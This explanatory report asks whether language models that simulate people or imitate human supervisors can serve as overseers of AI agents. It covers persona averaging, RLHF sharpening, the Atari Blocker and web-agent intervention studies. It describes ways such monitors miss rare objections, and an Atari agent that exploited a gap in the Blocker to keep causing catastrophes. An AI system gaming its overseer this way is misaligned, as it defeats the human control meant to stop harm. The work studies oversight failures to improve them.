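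Even when a simulation gets the percentage giving each answer right, it may combine opinions in ways that real people do not. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) studied these combinations in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, using three American surveys and the models Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-6.1-Sol. With ordinary demographic personas, simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's opinions. Political party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones.

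GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme, so these problems have not disappeared as models have improved. On the one survey where the researchers tested it, the spread of opinion within each party was 41 percent of the human figure. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) also found meaningful differences between human samples and those produced by GPT-5.4, with both a fast and a slow sampling method.

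Developers can try to restore variety by raising the temperature (a setting that makes a model's choices more random), telling the model to avoid stereotypes, or giving each persona a life story. Bang and colleagues found that these remedies weakened the excessive correlations mainly by making each persona less consistent. They measured consistency as follows:

reliability = variance between personas / (variance between personas + variance within one persona's repeated answers)

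One survey questioned people twice, ten days apart. When Qwen simulated the respondents with the remedies applied, its answers were only 33 to 59 percent as reliable as those of the real people. Real people moved from one side of an issue to the other in 8.1 percent of cases, compared with 14.9 to 18.1 percent for simulated people. A simulated overseer made more varied in this way might raise more objections, but many of them would be due to chance, so they would be weaker evidence that a case was dangerous.

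The researchers' alternative, latent-predisposition personas, gives each simulated person lasting differences from others in the same party. It works in four steps.

1. The researchers randomly assign each persona a level of political engagement and priorities among six values. They also give less engaged personas views on particular issues that differ from their party's. One strong Democrat, for example, is "somewhat more conservative" on climate policy than most people with similar politics.
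2. The model gives a probability for each possible answer.
3. The researchers sharpen these probabilities, so that a persona usually gives the same answer when asked again.
4. They adjust the results to match the real percentages for the whole population or for each party.

With Qwen, these personas reached 95 percent of human reliability and changed sides in 7.4 percent of cases. The overall difference between the simulated and human correlations was 1.68 for these personas, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people. When the researchers sharpened ordinary personas to similar reliability, the difference was 2.24 to 2.54.

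The improvement was less consistent on GPT-6.1-Sol. When the researchers adjusted its answers to match each party's real percentages, a simple instruction to hold mixed views gave an error of 1.91, compared with 2.22 for the new method. The method also requires real survey percentages and a list of the issues. An unusual opinion about one issue does not carry over to an issue that the prompt leaves out. This is a serious limitation for oversight because the important case may be one that nobody thought to list.

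Greater variety can make a simulation less accurate about individuals. Yu, Zhou and colleagues' *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) used three models to simulate 100 participants in the World Values Survey. Before answering, the model generated several opinions that someone with each of the person's traits might hold. On half of the 16 questions, it produced only one point of view regardless of the person's traits. On questions about gender, the method brought GPT-4o-mini's overall distribution of answers closer to the real one, but the share of individual answers it got right fell from 40 to 30 percent.

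### Describing opinions and acting them out

Researchers can have a model answer as one person at a time, or ask it what percentage of a group would give each answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the two approaches on political questions, questions about global issues, and people's interest in books. The table shows GPT-4's average total variation distance from the real answers, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible error. On this scale, the zoning simulation scored 0.31.

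| Method | Average distance from real answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 states the percentages | 0.229 |
| GPT-4 writes a sequence of 30 simulated answers | 0.278 |
| The probabilities GPT-4 gives to the possible answers | 0.550 |
| Comparison: every answer is equally common | 0.363 |
| Comparison: everyone gives the group's most common answer | 0.712 |

GPT-4's answer probabilities were concentrated on one or two answers, which made them less accurate than assuming that every answer was equally common. GPT-4 did much better when it stated the percentages. The researchers call the difference between describing a distribution and producing a matching set of answers the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Some of the error in the second row is unavoidable, since even 30 answers drawn from the real distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average.

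The problem appeared even when models did not have to guess anyone's opinion. The researchers told models how often a biased coin would land on heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to heads and tails did not match the rate in the prompt. The models came much closer when they stated percentages or generated longer sequences of flips.

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared how likely a model was to give each survey answer with the percentage of people it said would choose that answer. Across three models, the top answer differed between the two measures on 37 percent of World Values Survey questions. The paper also measured how varied the answers were, using entropy scaled so that 1 means every answer is equally common. In tests of six models on three other sets of questions, average entropy was 0.75 for people, 0.32 for the models'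 answer probabilities and 0.85 for their stated percentages. The models therefore showed much less disagreement than people when acting as respondents, and slightly more when estimating percentages.

A stated distribution can also look accurate for the wrong reason. One model's description of public opinion appeared to match Mongolia better than it matched 64 of the other 65 countries and regions, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly across the options, so a flat guess matched them well.

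*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models described distributions more accurately than they simulated them, while models trained specifically on human behavior tended to do the reverse. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating distributions and last at describing them.

The way a developer words the request could determine whether a model reports a minority objection. Suppose 10 percent of people would object to a remark. A model that answers as one person at a time might approve it every time, but the same model might say 10 percent if asked what share of people would object. The developer could then send the remark to a person for review. But if the model spreads its estimates too evenly across the possible answers, it may also report opposition to harmless remarks that almost nobody minds.

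### An opinion is not an intervention

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, studied a task closer to oversight. They had models answer as men and as women and rate how much a claim could harm certain groups, which fact-checkers use to decide what to review first. On claims about abortion, real men's and women's average ratings differed by just under 1 point. An early version of GPT-3.5 exaggerated the difference to 2.09 points. GPT-4 reduced it to 0.07, so a system using GPT-4 would have lost almost all of the disagreement between men and women.

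Model updates also changed judgments. When GPT-3.5 answered as men, its harm ratings for claims about Black Americans rose by about 2 points between two versions released in 2023. An update could therefore make a simulated overseer more or less likely to object, even if the prompt stayed the same. The researchers tested only models from 2023 and 2024, but none passed every check.

Even in this experiment, the models only rated claims and did not stop anything. A survey respondent answers a question someone else chose, and nothing happens as a result. An overseer must notice a problem among many routine actions and decide whether preventing it is worth an interruption. A simulator that reproduces public opinion perfectly might still miss a dangerous command because it fails to predict what the command would do.

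Survey questions about values also have no correct answer, so researchers cannot use them to measure an overseer's sensitivity. Many of these studies deliberately chose questions on which people disagree. Li and colleagues picked abortion and immigration, and Meister and colleagues used political questions on which demographic groups often differ. Researchers can use such questions to test whether a simulator loses minority objections, but can learn little from them about rare-case objections, such as the near-unanimous objection to deleting a production database.

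## Why simulated answers crowd toward the majority

Simulated people can give too few minority answers for several reasons. A model may answer as a typical member of each person's group would. Its training may have made common answers even more common. A developer may record only the model's most likely answer. All of these reduce minority objections, but they can also strengthen an objection that nearly everyone shares.

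### Persona averaging

A persona includes only some of what determines a person's answers. Two people of the same age, income and politics may disagree about a post, but a model given only those traits cannot distinguish them. If it gives the typical answer for that description, it gives the same answer for both.

The law of total variance shows how much disagreement this removes. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and for people divided into groups:

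total variance = variance between the groups' means + average variance within the groups

In the invented example below, two equal-sized groups rate the harm in a post from 1 (none) to 5 (severe), and nobody gives a 5.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 2 | 0.50 |
| Group B | 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 3 | 0.50 |
| Everyone | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 2.5 | 0.75 |
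| Simulated people | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The variance between the groups is 0.25 and the average variance within them is 0.50. A simulator that gives each person their group's typical rating reproduces only the variance between groups. Its overall mean is exactly right, but if a rating of 4 counts as an objection, it produces no objections, even though one in eight real people objects.

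The loss could be larger in real labelling tasks. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that the traits researchers put in personas explain less than 10 percent of the variance in people's labels on many tasks. A simulation that gave each persona the average label of people with its traits would therefore remove more than 90 percent of the variance on those tasks.

However, models do not simply average. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the recorded traits and values of one European Social Survey participant. They then compared each respondent's answers to 15 questions with the participant's own.

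| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona, relative to people's total variance | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variance explained by the persona, relative to the respondents' own total variance | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Correlation with the estimated typical answer for the persona | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

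The models exaggerated the differences between personas and lost most of the differences among people who share one. If they had only averaged, the first figure would have stayed at 0.19 for both models. The first two rows together imply that Gemini's answers had nearly 90 percent of the total variance in people's answers, so a check of overall spread could miss the problem. Running the same persona again helped little because the variation between runs was only 12 percent of the human variation that the persona didn't explain.

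The models also relied heavily on whichever trait was closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers withheld the most influential trait, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. A simulated overseer might therefore object to almost every request for data if its persona mentions a concern for privacy, and to almost none if it doesn't.

Richer personas may not solve this. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that they still fail to reproduce individuals, and cites replications of human studies in which the standard deviation within groups was 44.8 percent lower than among people for GPT-4 and 51.8 percent lower for Claude. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this tendency the "average persona". Fewer than half of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed measured variance, and most of those that did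 found less than among people.

*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that personas improved models' predictions of survey answers where people varied more and worsened them where people varied less. The pattern did not hold for every survey and model. Where it does hold, giving a simulated overseer a persona could make it less reliable on a command that nearly everyone would refuse.

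### How training sharpens a distribution

Training can narrow a model's answers even when the prompt contains no persona. The penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier state during RLHF is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let π₀(y) be the original model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) the tuned model's probability, r(y) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the probabilities π that maximise:

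Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative for every answer is zero under that constraint, which gives:

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant

Taking exponentials turns this into a rule for the tuned model:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add a hypothesis about the reward. They argue that raters favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias, and use the original model's probabilities to measure how familiar a text is. If u(y) is an answer's true usefulness and α is the strength of the bias, the reward is:

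r(y) = u(y) + α log π₀(y)

Substituting this into the rule gives:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(u(y)/β)

When all the answers are equally useful, the last factor cancels. The tuned model's probabilities are then the original ones raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled to add up to 1. Any positive α makes the power greater than 1, which increases the lead of the most common answer.

Suppose α equals β, so that the power is 2, and an objection starts at 10 percent:

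0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.01 / 0.82 ≈ 1.2 percent

The odds of an objection have fallen from 1:9 to 1:81. For a panel of 20 independent simulated people, the chance of at least one objection falls from 88 percent to about 22 percent.

To test for typicality bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful. When the gap in typicality grew by one standard deviation, the odds of this rose by 42 to 47 percent, depending on which model measured typicality. This supports a positive α, but they measured typicality per word fragment, so their estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, do not give the power for a whole answer.

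Sharpening can also happen without typicality bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the KL penalty pulls the tuned model toward answers the original model already favoured. Suppose the original model gives an answer 10 percent of the time, and the reward model has correctly learned that 10 percent of raters prefer it to the only alternative. With β equal to 1, the rule multiplies the original model's odds of 1 to 9 by the raters' odds of 1 to 9, which in effect counts the majority's lead twice and again reduces the answer to 1.2 percent.

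This does not make sharpening inevitable. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two answers with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio, however weak the penalty. When the rewards differ, a weak penalty can let that ratio change enormously. With a penalty weight β of 0.001, an extra reward of 0.1 for one answer multiplies the ratio in its favor by about 10⁴³.

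A minority answer could also receive the higher reward. By the same rule, an objection that starts at 10 percent becomes as common as approval if its reward is higher by β × log 9, or about 2.2β. A developer who rewards justified objections strongly enough could therefore make them more common than they were in the original model.

### Which stage of training narrows the answers?

If preference training were the main cause, most of the narrowing should happen at that stage. Ziaei (2026) tested this in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* by having successive versions of Llama 3.1 70B answer as World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries. The table shows the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones, so 1 means the simulated answers varied as much as the real ones.

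| Stage | Spread relative to people | Exact matches with individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After imitating example answers | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After preference training | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After training on checkable tasks | 0.60 | 50.6% |

Almost all of the narrowing happened before preference training, which slightly widened the spread of answers. Typicality bias in preference data therefore cannot explain most of the narrowing here. The original model's answers also varied more than people's do, so some of the variation it lost was excess.

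Zhang and colleagues got a different result when the same family of models wrote poems. Their measure of diversity fell from 45.4 percent in the original model to 20.8 percent after the imitation stage and 10.8 percent after preference training. Their derivation predicts the most sharpening when many different answers are equally good, as with poems. A model simulating a survey respondent instead chooses from a few fixed answers and has a persona to guide it.

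The imitation stage does not always narrow answers either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers are too varied and others' are too uniform, and that training on examples can move either kind of model toward the target. Developers can't use a simulator's training method alone to infer how much disagreement it has lost.

Newer models differ in how much they narrow the spread of answers. In Ziaei's test, GPT-5.4-mini's answers had 65 percent of the human spread, Claude Opus 4's had 60 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's had 87 percent. Gemini matched only 43 percent of individual answers, so its wider spread did not make it more accurate.

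### Picking only the most likely answer

Always taking a model's most likely answer removes even an objection with a probability of 49 percent. Lowering the sampling temperature brings a model closer to this. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as sharpening with a power of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, only the most likely answer remains. Training can also leave only one answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that maximising the reward with no penalty puts all of the probability on the answer with the highest reward.

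As in the "Das Man" study, accuracy scores reward giving the majority answer. In Ziaei's data, always giving each country's most common answer to a question would match 63.2 percent of individual answers while showing no disagreement within any country. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had trained on other questions from the same survey, matched 57.9 percent. Its answers had half the spread of the human answers overall, but only 11 percent for Nigeria.

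Raising that model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed 3.7 percent of its answers and moved its relative spread from 0.50 to 0.51. At a temperature of 1, a model samples from its unaltered probabilities, so the missing answers already had almost no probability. Ziaei did not test higher temperatures. In theory, a temperature of 2 would exactly undo sharpening that squared the probabilities, but it could not restore individual differences left out of the persona description.

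Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for why models describe disagreement better than they act it out. A sharpened model gives the most typical answer when asked for one, but when asked for several answers with their probabilities, it gives the most typical list, which can contain a realistic spread. When the researchers asked models to name a US state, the models kept returning to a few, such as California and Texas. Claude 4 Sonnet, when asked for the states with probabilities, gave figures close to how often each state appears in a large body of training text.

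### Agreement and disagreement in SimBench

The broadest test of these effects is SimBench, in which Hu and colleagues combined 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and economic choices. They scored 45 models by how much closer their predictions came to people's answers than a guess that every option is equally common:

score = 100 × (1 − distance of the prediction from people's answers / distance of the equal guess from people's answers)

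A perfect prediction scores 100, and guessing that all answers are equally common scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below zero. Models predicted stated opinions better than choices such as gambles and moral dilemmas, so they may be less accurate at simulating overseers, who must choose whether to stop something.

To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, the researchers compared 13 original models with their tuned versions. They grouped the questions by the entropy of people's answers, scaled from 0 to 1. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which tuning lowered the score. On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 means a split of roughly 76 to 24.

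An objection shared by 10 percent of people has an entropy of only 0.47, so it falls in the range where tuning helped. But tuning can improve the score while nearly eliminating the objection. If the original model estimates the objection's share at 35 percent and the tuned model estimates it at 1.2 percent, the error falls from 25 points to about 9.

Hu and colleagues also estimated that lower entropy in the tuned models' predictions lowered scores by 1.74 points, while other effects, probably including a better understanding of instructions, added 6.46, for an overall gain of 4.72. However, they read the original models' answers from internal probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. The tuned models scored far worse when the researchers used internal probabilities for both, so some of the apparent benefit of tuning depends on how the researchers obtained the answers.

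Researchers also disagree about what causes the trade-off. Hu and colleagues attribute it to the type of KL divergence used in RLHF, which they say favors a single peak. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best solution under the same divergence can have several peaks, and that the rewards and the strength of the penalty matter more than the type of divergence.

### What sharpening does to objections

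The effect of sharpening depends on how likely the objection was beforehand. The table applies the formula to a choice between objecting and approving.

| Chance of an objection before sharpening | Power 1.5 | Power 2 | Power 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (a reply whose tone a few people dislike) | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.001% |
| 10% (a remark that one group recognises as a slur) | 3.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 40% (a closely contested case) | 35% | 31% | 23% |
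| 98% (a command that deletes a production database) | 99.7% | 99.96% | 99.999% |

Like the majority-verdict overseer, a sharpened simulator raises fewer minority objections but mistakenly approves the database command less often. Sharpening with a power of 2 cuts these mistaken approvals from 2 in 100 to about 4 in 10,000.

This benefit requires the model to recognise the danger, because the formula uses the model's own probabilities, not the share of people who would really object. If the model doesn't recognise the danger, the same process can suppress the objection. Suppose a command is so unfamiliar that the original model gives an objection a probability of 40 percent, although 98 percent of people would object once they understood it. Sharpening with a power of 2 reduces the 40 percent to 31 percent, and picking the most likely answer reduces it to zero.

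If training has concentrated an AI reviewer's probabilities on its most likely verdict, it may approve a doubtful case almost every time, even if it only leaned toward approval before that training. This can happen even when the reviewer judges for itself and has no persona to average over.

### Predicting when raters will disagree

Most of this evidence comes from surveys, but Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, studied judgments closer to an overseer's. They asked models to predict what share of human raters would label a post as hate speech, find a certain kind of emotion in a text, or prefer one chatbot answer to another. They used five datasets and 60 setups, varying the models' size and type of reasoning, whether the prompt included labelled examples, and how the models expressed their predictions.

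The researchers compared models trained with RLHF to models trained to reason by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Both types were built on the same original models, and the researchers counted how often each came closer to the raters' actual split. On randomly chosen items, the models trained on verifiable rewards were closer in 62 percent of comparisons. On contested items, where between a third and a half of the raters disagreed with the majority, they were closer in only 18 percent. Longer reasoning did not significantly improve their results on the contested items.

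RLHF models that reasoned step by step before predicting beat the same models without such reasoning in 70 percent of comparisons on contested items, so written reasoning was not harmful in itself. Ni and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from training on tasks with a single correct answer, whereas a question about hate speech may have several defensible answers.

How the models expressed their predictions mattered more. On contested items, asking a model directly for the share of raters giving each verdict beat drawing ten separate verdicts from it in 98 percent of comparisons. Adding five labelled examples to the prompt improved predictions in 80 percent of comparisons on random hate speech items, but worsened them in every comparison on preferences between chatbot answers, the judgments that RLHF relies on.

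## Models that imitate a supervisor who seldom steps in

The second premise is that simulated overseers omit interventions as well as opinions. A simulated survey respondent tends to drop answers that few people give to a question. A model that imitates a supervisor learns from thousands of cases in which the person almost always let the action pass, so approval is the most common answer across cases, even if everyone would object to the few dangerous ones. The model may therefore fail to object in those cases, a risk the survey experiments could not test.

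### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested an image classifier, the Blocker, that imitated a human supervisor. It was far simpler than today's models, but they could count every catastrophe because they had defined one for each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A single safe move at the last moment could prevent any of these, so the overseer needed no skill at the game.

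Without oversight, the game-playing programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a person and then the Blocker oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

The Blocker gave each proposed move a score and blocked every move that scored above a threshold, rather than simply copying the person's rate of intervention. The researchers started with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raised it only until the program could learn the game. An imitator can therefore object more readily than the person it learned from, if its developer accepts the extra interruptions.

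In Pong, the same Blocker also worked on programs it had not trained with. One had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker still stopped every attempt it made.

Road Runner was harder because the program could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, which chases it. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers think the Blocker failed because this position looked unlike the others in its training data.

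They then checked the 20,000 frames that the Blocker had learned from, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and trained it again. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Many of the missing objections therefore came from mistakes in the human's labels.

The researchers also tried penalizing catastrophes heavily without blocking them. The programs kept causing catastrophes at a low rate in all three games. In Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier learning. Even after a program had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move ranged from one in a billion to 30 percent, so the Blocker had to stay in place as long as the program kept learning.

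### The cost of recording rare interventions

An imitator needs examples of interventions, and a person may have to watch for a long time to provide them. Saunders and colleagues estimated how long with a simple formula:

human time = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person takes to judge one frame, ρ is the number of frames for every catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the imitator needs. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, one frame in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker learned from 120 catastrophes:

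0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4 hours

The cost was low because the untrained program kept attempting the forbidden move. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and only about one frame in 100,000 was catastrophic. If the person had supervised such a program from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken much longer:

0.8 seconds × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days

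In four and a half hours, that person would have judged about 20,000 frames and most likely seen no catastrophe, so an imitator trained on this record would have had no objections to copy. An agent that rarely goes wrong gives its overseer fewer occasions to object, which makes it harder to train an imitator that can stop the agent when it does go wrong.

Some catastrophes also occur only in places that a program takes a long time to reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a program might need 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to supervise that many frames.

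To reduce the human work, "Trial without Error" suggests lowering ρ with a program that deliberately looks for catastrophes early in training, and lowering N with a classifier that learns from fewer examples. People could help the classifier by explaining why they blocked an action. Today's language models have already learned a lot about what goes wrong with databases and payments, so they may need far fewer examples than the Blocker did.

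Another suggestion was to call the person only when the program nears a dangerous or unfamiliar situation. But the system that decides when to call must then recognise every new kind of catastrophe, or at least that the situation is new. If it does neither, the person gets no chance to object.

### Predicting when people interrupt a web agent

A more recent paper, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026), studied interventions in ordinary web browsing. The researchers asked 20 people to complete 20 tasks each with an AI agent that worked in their browser. Ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, were the same for everyone, and participants chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the person could let it continue, pause it or take over. The researchers named the records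 of these 400 tasks CowCorpus.

People stepped in when the agent chose the wrong button, repeated itself, or ignored a preference such as a price limit. They also took over to help with dropdown menus and other parts of web pages the agent handled badly. Many of these interventions were help rather than objections, and few were critical.

The researchers then tested whether models could predict the interventions. At each step, a model received the task history, the current web page and the agent's proposed action, and chose whether to ask the user or let the agent continue. Some models worked from a prompt alone, like a simulator. The researchers also trained an imitator, using Google's open model Gemma 27B and 1,247 steps from other tasks.

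People had intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test, or 14.7 percent. A program that never predicts an intervention is therefore right 85.3 percent of the time. This class imbalance, where one answer is much more common than the other, makes accuracy misleading.

The number of interventions each model predicted is a better guide. It can be reconstructed from the published accuracy and F1 scores. F1 combines the share of predicted interventions that were right with the share of real ones that the model found:

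F1 = 2 × correct interventions / (2 × correct interventions + errors)

GPT-4o was 74.1 percent accurate, so it made about 65 errors in 251 steps. Its F1 score for interventions was 0.198, which implies that about 8 of the roughly 44 interventions it predicted were correct. It therefore missed 29 of the 37 interventions people made, and the other 36 errors were false alarms. The table applies the same method to the other models. Sensitivity and false alarm rate are measured against people's own interventions.

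| Overseer | Interventions predicted | Correct | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 8 | 22% | 17% | 74.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67 | 12 | 32% | 26% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 16 | 43% | 28% | 68.1% |
| Gemma 27B before training | 221 | 34 | 92% | 87% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 27B after training | 16 | 8 | 22% | 4% | 85.3% |
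| Asks at every step | 251 | 37 | 100% | 100% | 14.7% |

All of the prompted models predicted more interventions than people made, but mostly at the wrong steps. GPT-4o got 8 of its 44 steps right. If it had picked the steps at random, it would have got almost as many right, between 6 and 7 on average.

The trained Gemma intervened too rarely. It predicted 16 interventions, while people made 37. Eight of its predictions were correct, compared with the 2 or 3 expected from random guessing, so it had learned something about when people step in. But it missed the other 29 interventions, as many as GPT-4o missed, and had the same accuracy as a program that never intervenes. Training removed most of Gemma's false alarms, but also most of its correct interventions.

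These results support the second premise for the trained imitator but not for the prompted models. Counting objections would not distinguish a model that omits them from one that predicts them in the wrong places. Adding two worked examples to Claude's prompt reduced its predicted interventions from about 67 to 38, almost exactly the human number. Only about 6 of those were correct, no better than chance. The same change raised GPT-4o's predictions from about 44 to 68.

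Imitators also had trouble learning from people who seldom stepped in. The researchers grouped participants by how they worked with the agent, and trained a smaller model, LLaVA 8B, separately on three of the groups. One group intervened rarely and late, only 11 times in 131 steps, and usually finished the task themselves. The model trained on this group predicted the group's interventions less well than a model trained on a more active group, which intervened 37 times in 296 steps. Records from an active supervisor may therefore help an imitator stand in for a passive one.

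The researchers left a fourth group out of training and testing because its members never intervened. The test therefore overstates how often people intervene, and an imitator trained on everyone would have had an even larger share of approvals in its training data.

The estimates are also imprecise because the test includes only 37 interventions. Even if the steps were independent, a sensitivity of 8 in 37 would be compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 37 percent. The commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may better predict when a supervisor would step in.

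In a later trial, the researchers put the trained LLaVA models into the browser agent so that it asked for help only when the model predicted an intervention. Sixteen people used it, four of whom had taken part in the first study, and their average ratings were 36.8 percent higher than those for the original agent. Users evidently liked having fewer interruptions, but their ratings are weak evidence about missed objections, because a person who no longer checks each step may not notice the agent's mistakes.

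### Setting the threshold for an objection

An imitator that always gives the more likely verdict will object only when it puts the chance of a human intervention above 50 percent. When interventions are rare, that takes strong evidence. Bayes' rule shows how strong:

odds of an intervention = odds before seeing the case × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is the ratio of how often the signs in the case appear before an intervention to how often they appear at other times. In CowCorpus, the odds of an intervention before seeing the case are 37 to 214, so the ratio must be about 5.8 to make an intervention as likely as not. In Pong, with one catastrophe in 166 frames, it must be 165. If one case in 100,000 calls for an objection, it must be almost 100,000.

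The Blocker could meet this standard in Pong because a paddle near the bottom of the screen is an unmistakable sign of danger. Few dangers to a company's data are as easy to see. For example, an agent's command to delete a test database may look almost the same as one to delete the live database.

A lower threshold reduces the evidence needed. If an imitator objects whenever the chance of an intervention is above 1 percent, the signs in Pong need to be only about 1.7 times as common before an intervention as at other times. In the one-in-100,000 case, they still need to be about 1,000 times as common.

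The right threshold is C/L, the loss from an interruption divided by the loss from the harm. A threshold of 50 percent is right only if the loss from the harm is twice the loss from the interruption. If it is 1,000 times as large, the threshold should be 0.1 percent. A developer who chooses the imitator with the highest accuracy in effect treats critical objections as hardly more important than trivial ones.

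If every human intervention in the CowCorpus test was justified and missing one incurs a loss of L, the trained Gemma's total loss is 29L + 16C, compared with 251C for asking the user at every step. Of the options in the table, the trained Gemma has the lowest loss when L is between 2 and about 7 times C, and asking at every step has the lowest loss once L is more than 10 times C.

This calculation assumes that people read every request. If they approve many by reflex, as users of Claude Code may do, an agent that asks at every step could also miss critical objections. A cautious imitator has to interrupt only when doing so is likely to matter, which the prompted models in this test could barely do.

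### Simulated customers are too cooperative

Developers also use simulated customers to test AI agents for customer service. These simulators have to react to an agent's mistakes, so their task is closer to oversight than answering a survey is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, which tests how agents handle requests from airline and shop customers. People and simulators received the same instructions about what to ask for and dealt with the same agent.

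The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. At that highest rate, it failed about two-fifths less often than it did with people. It also succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to simulate people or write like them, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty following complex instructions.

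When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3 percent of people's. One percent were three words or shorter, compared with 29 percent of people's. GPT-4o was also more than twice as likely as people to change its approach or ask for something else. Simulators in general used less accusatory language than people.

In one airline task, the customer wanted to change a trip from New York to Chicago, and the agent found the wrong reservations. The person refused the agent's action and repeatedly told it that it had the wrong reservation. The GPT-4o simulator instead apologised for not knowing the right number and told the agent to add three bags to a different trip, from Seattle to Dallas. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a pattern, so it doesn't show how often such approvals happen.

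Simulators were also more generous when they rated the agent afterwards. On average, GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, although the paper's summary describes simulated feedback as uniformly more positive. A simulated overseer might therefore notice an unfinished task but give too little weight to what made the experience bad for the customer.

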